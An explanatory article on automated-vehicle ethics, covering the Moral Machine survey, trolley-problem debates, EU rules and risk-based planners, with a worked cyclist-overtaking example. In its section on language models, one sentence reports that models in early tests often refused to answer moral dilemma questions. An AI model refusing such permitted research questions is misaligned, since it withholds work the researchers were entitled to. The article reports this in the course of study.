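Participants were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a relative, they rated their likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that always protected its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people think everyone would be better off with cars that minimise deaths, but each person is tempted to make an exception for their own car.

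The usual solution to a social dilemma is a law, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. A law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying a safer technology. Suppose automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the law would prevent five more. A one-year delay would then cancel out 200 years of the law's benefit.

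These answers date from 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car. The worry about buyers also matters less for robotaxis, whose passengers don't choose the software, although they can still choose another way to travel.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey of this kind is a website, the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016. Visitors chose what a driverless car with failed brakes should do when each of two possible outcomes would kill a different group of one to five characters. Each session had 13 dilemmas, with two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters, and one that was entirely random. The software also varied whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and who would die if the car stayed on course.

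In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and estimated how much each feature changed a character's probability of being spared. For age the difference was 0.49, so participants choosing between a young group and an old one saved the young about three times out of four.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status. They cared little whether the car changed course or whether the victims were its passengers.

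Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the answers of visitors from each country and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. In the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for the young was much weaker. Visitors in the Southern cluster, mostly Latin America and places with French influence, had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women and fit people. Visitors from countries with a wider gap between rich and poor favoured high-status characters more strongly.

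The visitors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. But nearly half a million of them also gave their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these factors reversed any of the preferences. So a representative sample might well have the same preferences, but hold them more or less strongly.

### Turning the answers into a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.25 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the same website to build software that selects an outcome. They intended it only for cases in which the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. The procedure has four steps:

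1. **Collect.** Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The software describes each outcome with 23 numbers, which cover how many of each of 20 kinds of character die, the total, whether they are passengers, and whether they were crossing legally.
2. **Learn.** For each voter, the software estimates a weight for every number. An outcome's score is the sum of its numbers multiplied by their weights.
3. **Summarise.** The software averages the weights of all the voters.
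4. **Choose.** In an emergency, the car scores the outcomes still available with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score.

The learning step allows for inconsistent answers. If x and z are the lists of numbers for two outcomes and β is a voter's list of weights, the probability that the voter picks x over z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A voter who scores two outcomes equally picks each one half the time, and a voter whose scores differ by one point picks the higher-scoring outcome 84% of the time. The software looks for the weights that make the voter's answers most likely.

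Averaging in advance makes the last step fast enough for a car and avoids an argument about which voting system to use. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, once the weights are averaged, every voting rule accepts the outcome with the highest score if the rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because it gained support.

But averaging voters' weights can produce a choice that most of them oppose. Suppose a car must kill either two adults or one child, and there are three voters. All three count an adult's death as 1 point of harm. Two of them also count a child's death as 1 point, while the third counts it as 7, so the average for a child is 3. The car kills the adults because their deaths total 2 points and the child's counts as 3, although two of the three voters would have spared the adults.

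Such reversals seem to be rare in the real data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged weights with a simulated vote among the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two methods chose the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but this comparison doesn't test whether the individual models were right. Each visitor had made only about 14 comparisons, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simpler simulation with ten features, 30 comparisons per voter produced the right winner 84.3% of the time.

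The procedure also gives no guidance in ordinary traffic. Whether the car behind the cyclist stays back, squeezes past or crosses the line, nobody is certain to die, so all three options count as zero deaths. The procedure therefore gives no reason to prefer a gap of 1.5 m to one of 0.5 m. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm.

### Would a car ever have to choose?

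Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that these cases are too contrived to be useful and should not inform engineering or policy. *How Safe Are Driverless Cars?*, a summary of their argument, gives the example of a driver who notices a girl on a bicycle and a homeless man at the roadside. The driver tries to avoid both and hardly ever has to choose between them.

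The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also argues that a car probably won't face a dilemma while going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice. If it is going too fast to avoid one, it probably can't control who gets hurt.

Rough figures support this argument in towns. Suppose a car reacts in 0.3 seconds and can brake or swerve at 6 m/s². From 30 mph it stops in about 19 m. If people appear 12 m ahead, it can move only about 1 m sideways, half its own width, before it reaches them. If they appear 18 m ahead, it has time to swerve around them, but braking alone would cut the impact to about 8 mph, so swerving would not be justified if it killed someone else. The argument is weaker on fast roads. At 60 mph, with people 50 m ahead, a car that only brakes still hits them at about 33 mph, and it has time to reach another lane instead.

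Human drivers occasionally face something like this. In March 2015, a bus driver on a South African mountain pass swerved on a sharp corner to avoid two cyclists, and the bus overturned, killing three passengers, according to Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?*. Smith answers that a prudent vehicle will usually drive carefully enough to avoid such situations, or to stop quickly if they arise.

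### What the car doesn't know

Visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who was in the road and who would die. Awad and colleagues admit that this certainty is technologically unrealistic. A real car can't tell a doctor from an executive, and Smith doubts that it could even determine how many people are in the next vehicle or accurately predict the harm a manoeuvre would cause.

Smith also points out that automatic emergency systems sometimes detect objects that aren't there. This is a serious problem for any rule that sacrifices passengers. If a car met a real dilemma once every billion miles and falsely detected one every 100 million miles, ten out of every eleven sacrifices would save nobody. Smith would rather give weights to a few general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding humans, avoiding obstacles and staying in lane, and accept that they will sometimes fail.

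The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids think better sensors wouldn't solve the problem. "Reasoning about risks and uncertainty is categorically different from reasoning about known facts," they write, in a passage that Keeling (2019) quotes in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. Someone who would sacrifice a passenger if that were certain to save ten people might not do so for a 20% chance of saving them, and neither the Moral Machine nor the six American surveys included that choice. Trolley cases also leave out who caused the danger and any special duty a manufacturer owes to its passengers.

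### Preferences that the law rules out

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published a set of rules, which Awad and colleagues compare with their results. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as most visitors did. Rule 9 prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, which contradicts one of the strongest preferences in the survey. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But the German rules forbid those who create a risk from sacrificing people who aren't involved. In one of the six American surveys, participants gave high marks to a car that swerves into one pedestrian to save ten, which seems to break that rule.

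The binding counterpart in the EU is Annex II of the European Commission's 2022 approval rules, which bans weighting people by personal characteristics. The ban doesn't list the characteristics, but age, sex, fitness and social status must be among them. It doesn't mention numbers, so it seems to allow choosing by the number of lives at stake. Under a neighbouring provision, a vehicle's strategy for avoiding collisions should take people's vulnerability into account. The two provisions are compatible if "vulnerable" refers to how people are travelling, such as by bicycle rather than by car. If it also covers being a child, a manufacturer would have to work out how to protect children more without weighting anyone by age.

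Without the banned features, the main preferences left in the Moral Machine data are to save people rather than pets, more people rather than fewer, and, less strongly, pedestrians who are crossing legally. A regulator could have predicted the first two without a survey of 40 million decisions. Awad and colleagues don't want governments simply to follow the survey, but they argue that a government which gives children no special status should be ready to explain why, because there will be a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. Preparing such explanations is a much better use of the data than setting a pass mark.

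Some critics of trolley cases also want the public involved, but differently. Himmelreich wants a political compromise on how vehicles trade safety against mobility, efficiency and environmental impact in everyday situations, such as approaching a crossing with limited visibility. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, distinguish the moral question "what shall I do?", which a driver faces, from the political question "what shall we do?", which a community faces when it regulates a fleet. They think a survey in which each visitor imagines being in charge of one car addresses the wrong question.

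### The case for trolley problems

Keeling replies that trolley cases can be useful even if they never happen. The ideal gas law describes real gases well enough to be useful, although no gas is ideal. Similarly, an artificial case removes all but one or two features, so we can see whether those features matter morally. If they do, they probably also matter in messier situations.

One of Keeling's examples is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could brake and let the motorcycle kill several pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Hardly anyone would demand that, so something else must matter, such as the difference between killing people and letting them die. De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez call avoiding harm the main safety goal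 for any driver, but the example shows that this goal is incomplete.

Keeling's answer to Nyholm and Smids uses the standard theory of decisions under risk. For each action, a vehicle multiplies the probability of every possible outcome by the value of that outcome, and adds up the results:

expected value = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Sensors and prediction software can supply the probabilities (p) but not the values (u), which trolley cases help people choose. When a car approaches a crossing, uncertainty about whether a pedestrian will step out makes the calculation harder, but somebody still has to decide how bad each outcome would be.

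This seems right, and it applies to the cyclist too. If the car passes with a gap of 0.5 m, the car itself puts the cyclist at risk. If it stays behind, an impatient driver further back may overtake the queue and put someone else at risk. Anyone who thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it has a reason to treat those two risks differently, even if they are the same size. A separate family of ethical models deals with how to divide risk between people in ordinary driving.

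But Keeling's argument doesn't support the vote. Keeling accepts a decisive objection to programming a car with instructions taken from trolley cases, because the car lacks the necessary knowledge and developers don't build driving software that way. Keeling also thinks public acceptance is necessary but not enough, since a majority can favour an immoral principle. So the cases can help philosophers and engineers decide which considerations a vehicle's software should weigh, but polls about them are a poor test of whether the vehicle drives well. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) likewise calls it a mistake to use dilemmas as benchmarks for whether an algorithm acts ethically.

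### Judging ordinary traffic

Researchers have started to ask people about more realistic driving. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) gave 457 professional ethicists everyday scenes with human drivers, such as a mother taking her child to school who meets a yellow light. The scenes varied in whether the driver was a good or bad person, obeyed or broke a traffic rule, and had a minor collision or none. Half of the ethicists read a description, and half watched an animated video of the same events. The ethicists rated what the driver did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

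| Average rating | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Driver kept the rule | 3.79 | 4.94 |
| Driver broke the rule | 5.17 | 3.28 |

The ethicists who read the text preferred the drivers who broke the rule, while those who watched the video preferred the drivers who kept it. Collisions lowered the ratings by about 2 points in the text but barely changed them in the video. Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation for the reversal. A regulator who based a pass mark on such ratings could reverse the verdict by changing the survey's format.

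The ethicists' own moral theories made no significant difference to their ratings, which is encouraging for agreement about everyday driving. The driver's character influenced ratings most, both among the ethicists and among 146 students who watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen. This is partly because the bad drivers were very bad (one was an abusive parent). Character is hard to apply to software, but Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a vehicle's braking or its courtesy at junctions could play a similar role.

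### Language models and the same dilemmas

Developers have begun to put language models into vehicles and robots, so researchers now give the models these dilemmas too. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, on up to 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios each. Larger models answered more like the human visitors. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance between model and human answers by about 21%, and models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to the human answers.

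Takemoto describes this as better moral judgement, but a model scores well by sharing every human preference, including those for young, fit and high-status people. A model that followed the EU rule and ignored age would be at least 0.49 away from the human answers for that reason alone. A perfect score would require favouring the young, so it would be evidence that a vehicle's design was illegal in Europe.

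*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that take in both pictures and text became less sensitive to the number of lives at stake and stopped distinguishing between demographic groups when they saw a dilemma as an image. The first change would be a fault in a car, but European law requires the second. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports a more basic problem in early tests, where the models often refused to answer.

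*CARE-Drive* (2026) describes a test closer to everyday driving, in which a model must decide whether to overtake a cyclist on a road where overtaking is forbidden. The researchers present the scene with and without a list of human reasons, such as safety, legality and efficiency. They then vary the time to collision with oncoming traffic, whether a vehicle is waiting behind, and how urgent the passenger's journey is, and record how the decision changes. A regulator could run the same variations on a test track without asking anyone to choose who should be harmed in a crash.

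## How do risk-based ethical models choose between manoeuvres?

The way a car passes a cyclist changes how likely each person nearby is to get hurt, even though the car almost never has to choose a victim. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argues that this makes ordinary driving an ethical matter. A vehicle's position in its lane, the room it leaves a pedestrian and its following distance all carry some risk of a crash. When software makes these choices for a whole fleet, slightly uneven risks add up to a real difference in who gets injured.

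In an example Goodall takes from a patent, an automated car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large lorry on its left and a small car on its right. A crash with the small car would do less damage overall, so the software steers away from the lorry and closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, lorry drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without either group having been asked. Goodall thinks this may be legal but seems unfair.

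Goodall proposes risk management as an alternative to trolley problems. It multiplies the penalty for each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In a Google patent that Goodall describes, a car waits behind a lorry that blocks its view of a traffic light, and must decide whether to move left for a better look. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a penalty of 20,000 points and a probability of 0.01%, which adds 2 points. Hitting a pedestrian has a penalty of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which adds 1. All the crash risks together come to 6.5 points, and losing some sensor information adds 1.5. Interfering with a planned right turn adds 50, so with these example figures, a car that plans to turn right stays where it is, mainly for convenience.

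Goodall counts it as an advantage that anyone can read and adjust such a calculation. The calculation also always produces a recommendation, and it avoids the absurd choices that a strict ranking can require, such as accelerating for a 1% chance of avoiding a collision when braking would have made the collision gentle. But a total of the risks doesn't show who bears them. A car that keeps a longer gap behind vehicles that do a lot of damage in crashes would have more of its crashes with small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer. A planner therefore needs a rule for dividing risk as well as for reducing it.

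### From candidate paths to a risk for each person

The most fully worked-out planner of this kind comes from the Technical University of Munich. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the method, and Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis, adds weights from a survey and more tests. The planner repeats these steps ten times a second:

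1. Generate many candidate paths for the next two seconds, by combining different sideways movements with different speeds.
2. Predict where everyone else will be. For every tenth of a second, a neural network gives each road user a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The collision probability is roughly the share of that spread that falls on the space the car would occupy.
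3. Estimate how badly each person would be hurt in each possible collision.
4. Multiply probability by harm to get a risk for each person on each path.
5. Set aside the paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
6. Calculate a cost for each remaining path and drive the cheapest.

The harm estimate starts with how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, the change is

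Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a closing speed of 8 m/s. The cyclist's speed changes by about 7.5 m/s and the car's by less than 0.5 m/s.

A second formula turns this into a harm score between 0 and 1:

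H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, so that H is the probability of at least a serious injury. They fitted separate constants for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people, and for vehicles H also depends on which side is hit. They left out age, sex and damage to property.

The car might hit the same cyclist at any of several moments along a path, and these chances aren't independent, so adding them up would count some of the risk twice. The planner keeps the highest value instead:

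R = the maximum of p × H along the path

### Four terms for dividing the risk

The planner then has a list of risks for each path. Each pairing of the car with another road user adds two risks to the list, one for the car and one for the other road user. Four terms convert the list into a cost. In the formulas, n is the number of risks in the list.

| Term | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
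| Total risk | J_B = (sum of all R) / n | the lowest risk overall |
| Equality | J_E = average difference in R over all pairs | similar risks for everyone |
| Worst-off | J_M = (highest H)^γ | the mildest worst injury, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | J_R = sum of r × R, with r from 0 to just under 1 | less weight for people who caused the danger |

The exponent γ scales the worst-off term down, because it leaves out the collision probabilities, which are usually tiny. The overall risk cost is

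J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B / n)·J_R

The weights w determine how much each term matters. The planner adds costs for delay and discomfort to J before it compares the paths.

The responsibility term, r, reduces how much someone's risk counts in the total. If r is 0.5, the planner counts half of that person's risk. To assign responsibility, the planner works out the area that each road user could physically and legally reach. If a collision could happen only outside a cyclist's area, for instance because the cyclist would have to run a red light to get there, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because they bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues keep r below 1 so that everyone's risk still counts, but they don't say what r should be for any particular violation.

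Risk-based ethical models combine several terms because each one leads to bad choices when used alone. Minimising total risk can place all the danger on one person. Minimising the harm to whoever would be worst off can mean accepting a near-certain injury to avoid a slightly worse one that will hardly ever happen.

### Passing the cyclist

The risks in this example are invented. One unit is a one in ten million chance of death. As before, only option C crosses the centre line.

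| Option | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total | Highest individual risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| B: squeeze past | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| C: pass with more room | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Option A has the lowest total risk. Option C is best for the worst-off person, since nobody's risk is above 2, and it also distributes risk most equally. Option B is not the best by any of these measures.

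The total leaves out the time that everyone loses in option A. If the planner adds more than one unit for the delay, A's total exceeds 6 and choosing the lowest total also leads to C. Goodall quotes American government values from 2015 of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At those rates, one unit of risk is worth 94 cents, or about four minutes. A car behind a 12 mph cyclist loses three minutes a mile compared with driving at 30 mph, so with one passenger it should cross the line if the planner predicts it will be stuck for more than about 1.4 miles. If the time of four drivers queuing behind also counts, the distance falls to about 500 yards. The choice then depends less on which theory of fairness the planner uses than on whether it counts the queuing drivers' time.

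The planner's worst-off term considers only how bad a collision would be, not how likely it is, so it differs slightly from the worst-off column. In option A, the worst plausible case is that the cyclist falls and the car hits them at 12 mph. In option C, the car passes at 30 mph and could hit the cyclist at a closing speed of 18 mph, or hit an oncoming car head-on. The planner's term therefore selects A, while limiting the highest individual risk selects C. Both count as protecting the worst-off, so a regulator who asked for that without giving a formula could get either manoeuvre.

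The responsibility term can change the choice more drastically. If the cyclist is riding illegally and the planner sets r at 0.5, the cyclist's risks count for half as much, and option A still has the lowest total. But if r is above 0.875, even if it is kept below 1, option B has the lowest total, and the car passes the cyclist with half a metre to spare.

### A limit on acceptable risk

The planner rules out every path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk before it compares the rest. In an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, a car is driving behind cyclists. Overtaking them would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, so the car stays behind, no matter how much time it loses. They compare the limit to a speed limit, which also sets how much danger society accepts in exchange for mobility.

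Geisslinger tested the idea in a simulation with a slow scooter and a line of oncoming lorries. Without a risk limit, the car overtook the scooter. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind, although it had no rule about scooters or safe gaps. This required the planner to look two seconds ahead. With only one second, it could start a manoeuvre before it could detect the danger. Even two seconds may not be enough, because passing the 12 mph cyclist at 30 mph takes nearly four.

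If every path exceeds the limit, the planner compares them all again on risk alone, ignoring delay and comfort. This is sensible in an emergency, but it has an odd effect when the limit is very strict. Suppose that the delay in option A counts as 3 units and the limit applies to each person separately. With a limit of 3, only option C is allowed, so the car overtakes. With a limit of 1, no option is allowed, so the planner selects A, which has the lowest total risk, and the car waits even though A also exceeds the limit.

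### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger tested several versions of the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems. Some scenarios were recorded from real traffic in the United States, Europe and China, and others were invented to be dangerous. A "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard planner had no risk terms. The table gives the harm from all simulated crashes, where 1 is the worst possible injury to one road user.

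| Planner | Own vehicle | Other protected road users | Unprotected road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Three terms combined | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Considering risk at all made the biggest difference. Even the selfish planner caused only slightly more than half the harm of the standard planner, because avoiding a collision usually protects both sides.

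Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner reduced harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people by 56% and increased harm to its own vehicle by 6%. Geisslinger presents this shift as intended. But harm to people in other vehicles also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23, so the planner protected cyclists partly by shifting harm to these people.

The individual terms also had unexpected effects. The equality planner was best for unprotected people, but it caused 36% more total harm than the planner that minimised total risk. The worst-off planner did almost as badly as the standard one, and was worse for unprotected people than the selfish planner. The combined planner's results were very close to those of the planner that minimised total risk alone, so the extra terms achieved little in these scenarios.

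Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because there were few crashes. The gap between the combined and selfish totals is 0.33, less than one severe injury. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so some crashes were unavoidable. A car that slowed down could be hit from behind by a driver who would have braked in real life. Because the traffic didn't react, Geisslinger also couldn't test the responsibility term. A maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 reduced the combined planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a stricter limit of one in a million brought it back up to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the traffic not reacting.

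In a single scenario, the planners' paths looked almost the same, and differences in harm appeared only over the whole set of scenarios. An examiner in the passenger seat probably could not tell a selfish planner from a fair one. When the paper came out, TUM (2023) announced plans to test the software on the road with the research vehicle EDGAR.

### Learning from risk, and seeing it from the other side

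Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, take the risk calculation from this planner and use it to train software by trial and error. Their system earns rewards for driving well, while a separate cost adds up the collision probability and harm it creates for everyone. Training looks for the best driving that keeps the cost below a threshold η:

maximise (reward) − λ × (cost − η)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily risk counts during training. It rises when the cost is above the threshold and falls when it is below, so nobody has to set λ by hand, although someone still has to choose η. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the system replays them more often while it learns. Li and Okhrin report that it had lower ethical risk than other methods and drove no worse. However, the software predicted the movements of pedestrians and cyclists, whom the system is supposed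 to protect, by adding some random error to their true recorded paths, which a real car would not have.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, change the risk calculation more fundamentally. They object that earlier planners calculate everyone's risk from the automated vehicle's point of view. When an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its sensors may show plenty of room, but the other driver doesn't know that and may react badly when the car appears. They therefore calculate each risk twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with the other road user's uncertainty about the car. They are right about uncertainty, but they seem wrong to say that the earlier planner ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt, since that planner's harm formula gives a cyclist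 and a car very different values.

One study compared three planners in 683 simulated scenarios, mostly at T-junctions. An egoistic planner minimised the risk to its own vehicle, an altruistic one minimised the risk to other road users, and a collective one minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the risk to its own vehicle by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the highest overall risk of the three because it put its own vehicle in so much danger.

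The collective planner also changed its driving according to how predictable it was to others. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily anticipate its movements. When they were less certain, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back. In the cyclist example, it would treat a rider who hasn't noticed the car differently from one who has just looked over their shoulder, as a considerate driver does. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, as low, moderate or high, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. As in Geisslinger's tests, the other vehicles did not react.

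### Ethical Valence Theory

The Ethical Valence Theory, proposed by Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, compares individual claims to protection rather than calculating a total. Everyone affected by a manoeuvre has a claim, which is stronger the more harm the person would suffer and the higher their "valence", meaning how much society thinks that kind of road user deserves protection. A "moral profile" then determines how the passengers' claims compare with everyone else's. An altruistic profile might protect whoever has the strongest claim unless this seriously endangers the passengers, while a more self-interested one might protect the passengers first unless the danger to others is too great.

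The cyclist example needs only a simplified version, in which the cyclist has a valence of 3 and people in cars have a valence of 1. The strength of each claim is valence multiplied by risk.

| Option | Cyclist's claim | Oncoming driver's claim | Passenger's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| B: squeeze past | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| C: pass with more room | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Under an altruistic profile, the car chooses the option whose strongest claim is smallest, which is C. If the profile also caps the passenger's risk at 1.5 units, C is ruled out and the car stays behind. Under a profile that puts the passenger first, the car chooses B, unless the profile also caps the risk to others at, say, 10 units, in which case the car chooses A. The choice therefore depends on the profile at least as much as on the valences.

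The theory is useful because it requires developers to state openly whose claims take priority. It can also describe vehicles that would be illegal in the EU, such as ones that prioritise their passengers or base valence on age. Basing valence on whether someone is riding a bicycle would probably be legal.

### The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

The philosopher Veljko Dubljević, who developed the Agent-Deed-Consequence model with Eric Racine, wants automated vehicles to consider more than outcomes. The model breaks a moral judgement into three intuitive ones, about the agent's character and intentions, the deed, and its consequences. An action is acceptable if all three are positive and unacceptable if all three are negative. When they conflict, good intentions and a good result can partly make up for a bad deed, such as breaking a law.

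To apply the model, someone rates each part and adds up the ratings. When the driver is software, "agent" has to mean something like the attitude the driving displays. In the ratings below, which are also invented, +1 is good and −1 is bad. The consequences include delay as well as risk.

| Option | Agent | Deed | Consequences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | +1 (patient) | +1 (lawful) | 0 (safe but slow) | +2 |
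| B: squeeze past | −1 (pushy) | −1 (ignores the Highway Code's advice) | −1 (dangerous) | −3 |
| C: pass with more room | +1 (considerate) | −1 (crosses a solid line) | +1 (safe and quick) | +1 |

The car stays behind the cyclist. If the cyclist slows to 10 mph and the road is clear, crossing the line becomes legal, the deed score for option C changes to +1, and the model chooses C with a total of +3. The other models in this section would need an extra term to reflect whether crossing is legal. The choice also depends on the weights, because the model chooses C even at 12 mph if consequences count more than twice as much as the other parts.

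The ratings have to be based on people's intuitions, which are not very stable. Cecchini and colleagues varied the same three things in their driving scenes, and ethicists judged rule-breaking differently when they read the scenes than when they watched them. A developer who took the ratings for deeds from the written version would teach a car to break rules.

### How wrong can the estimates be?

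All the models that calculate risk depend on probabilities that nobody knows precisely. In the cyclist example, option A has the lowest total risk, with 5 units against 6 for option C. If the cyclist's risk in option A is really 5.1 units instead of 4, C has the lowest total, so an error of less than 30% in one number changes the choice. Option B would have the lowest total only if its estimate of 12 units for the cyclist were more than twice the true value. The calculation is therefore good enough to reject B, the close pass, but not to choose between waiting and crossing the line.

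Geisslinger acknowledges that the planner's probabilities reflect only uncertainty about where others will go, not sensor errors about where they are now. The bell curves also assign some probability to places a vehicle can't reach, such as the far side of a wall, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision on the road itself. Geisslinger suggests using distributions that stay within the road. Developers can check the probabilities against data. Across many moments when the software predicted a one in a thousand chance of a collision, about one in a thousand should have led to one.

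The harm scale is harder to correct because it involves a moral choice. It measures the chance of a serious injury or worse, so a collision that would probably break a cyclist's leg can score as highly as one that would probably kill them. Geisslinger and colleagues partly chose this scale to avoid deciding whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability. That is understandable, but when the two collisions score the same, the scale gives a planner no basis for choosing the broken leg over the death.

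### Who sets the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues did not settle on weights in the original paper. They used equal ones for their tests and hoped that society would eventually agree on a set. Geisslinger then ran an online survey to find some. Each participant answered nine questions about two imaginary people, with no mention of traffic. In one question, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other unharmed. The second gives one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of a harm of 1, the worst possible. The total risk is 0.48 either way, so the choice depends on whether the participant cares more about equality, which favours the second option, or about avoiding the worst harm, which favours the first.

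After Geisslinger removed people who clicked through too quickly, 247 participants remained. On average, they gave a weight of 53.5% to total risk, 34.7% to the worst-off and 11.7% to equality. The three principles could account for all nine answers from 81% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. This is fairly good evidence that the principles describe how people think about such questions, but not that the average weights are right. About 80% of the participants were men, most were young and many were German, and their individual weights varied widely.

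Even a small equality weight can decide which manoeuvre the car chooses. With the survey's weights for total risk and equality, option C scores 1.06 and option A scores 1.20. The lower score wins, so the car crosses the line, although A has the lower total risk. Any equality weight above about 0.07 would also lead the car to choose C. These scores leave out the worst-off term, which needs harm scores that the example doesn't have. Geisslinger acknowledges that an average of conflicting views is a compromise rather than a consensus, and suggests that future surveys ask people whether they could accept a particular setting rather than which one they prefer.

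Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, found the same problem when they simulated almost the same manoeuvre. Their car follows a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road with a double solid line and no oncoming traffic. They scored four possible paths from the viewpoints of a policymaker who wants drivers to obey the law, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants to be safe and comfortable. With the three viewpoints weighted equally, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which path was chosen.

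A close pass should not score best on a test that includes the cyclist's safety, but it did, and the formulas may explain why. Suryana and colleagues set one constant at 0.2 throughout, so each metre too close to the cyclist lowers the safety part of the cyclist's score by only about 18%. The cyclist's score also falls the longer the car follows, which counts against staying behind. The weights were equal, but the result depends as much on how steeply each score falls as on the weights. Suryana and colleagues don't endorse the illegal pass. They present the method as a way to expose such conflicts and leave the choice of weights to future work.

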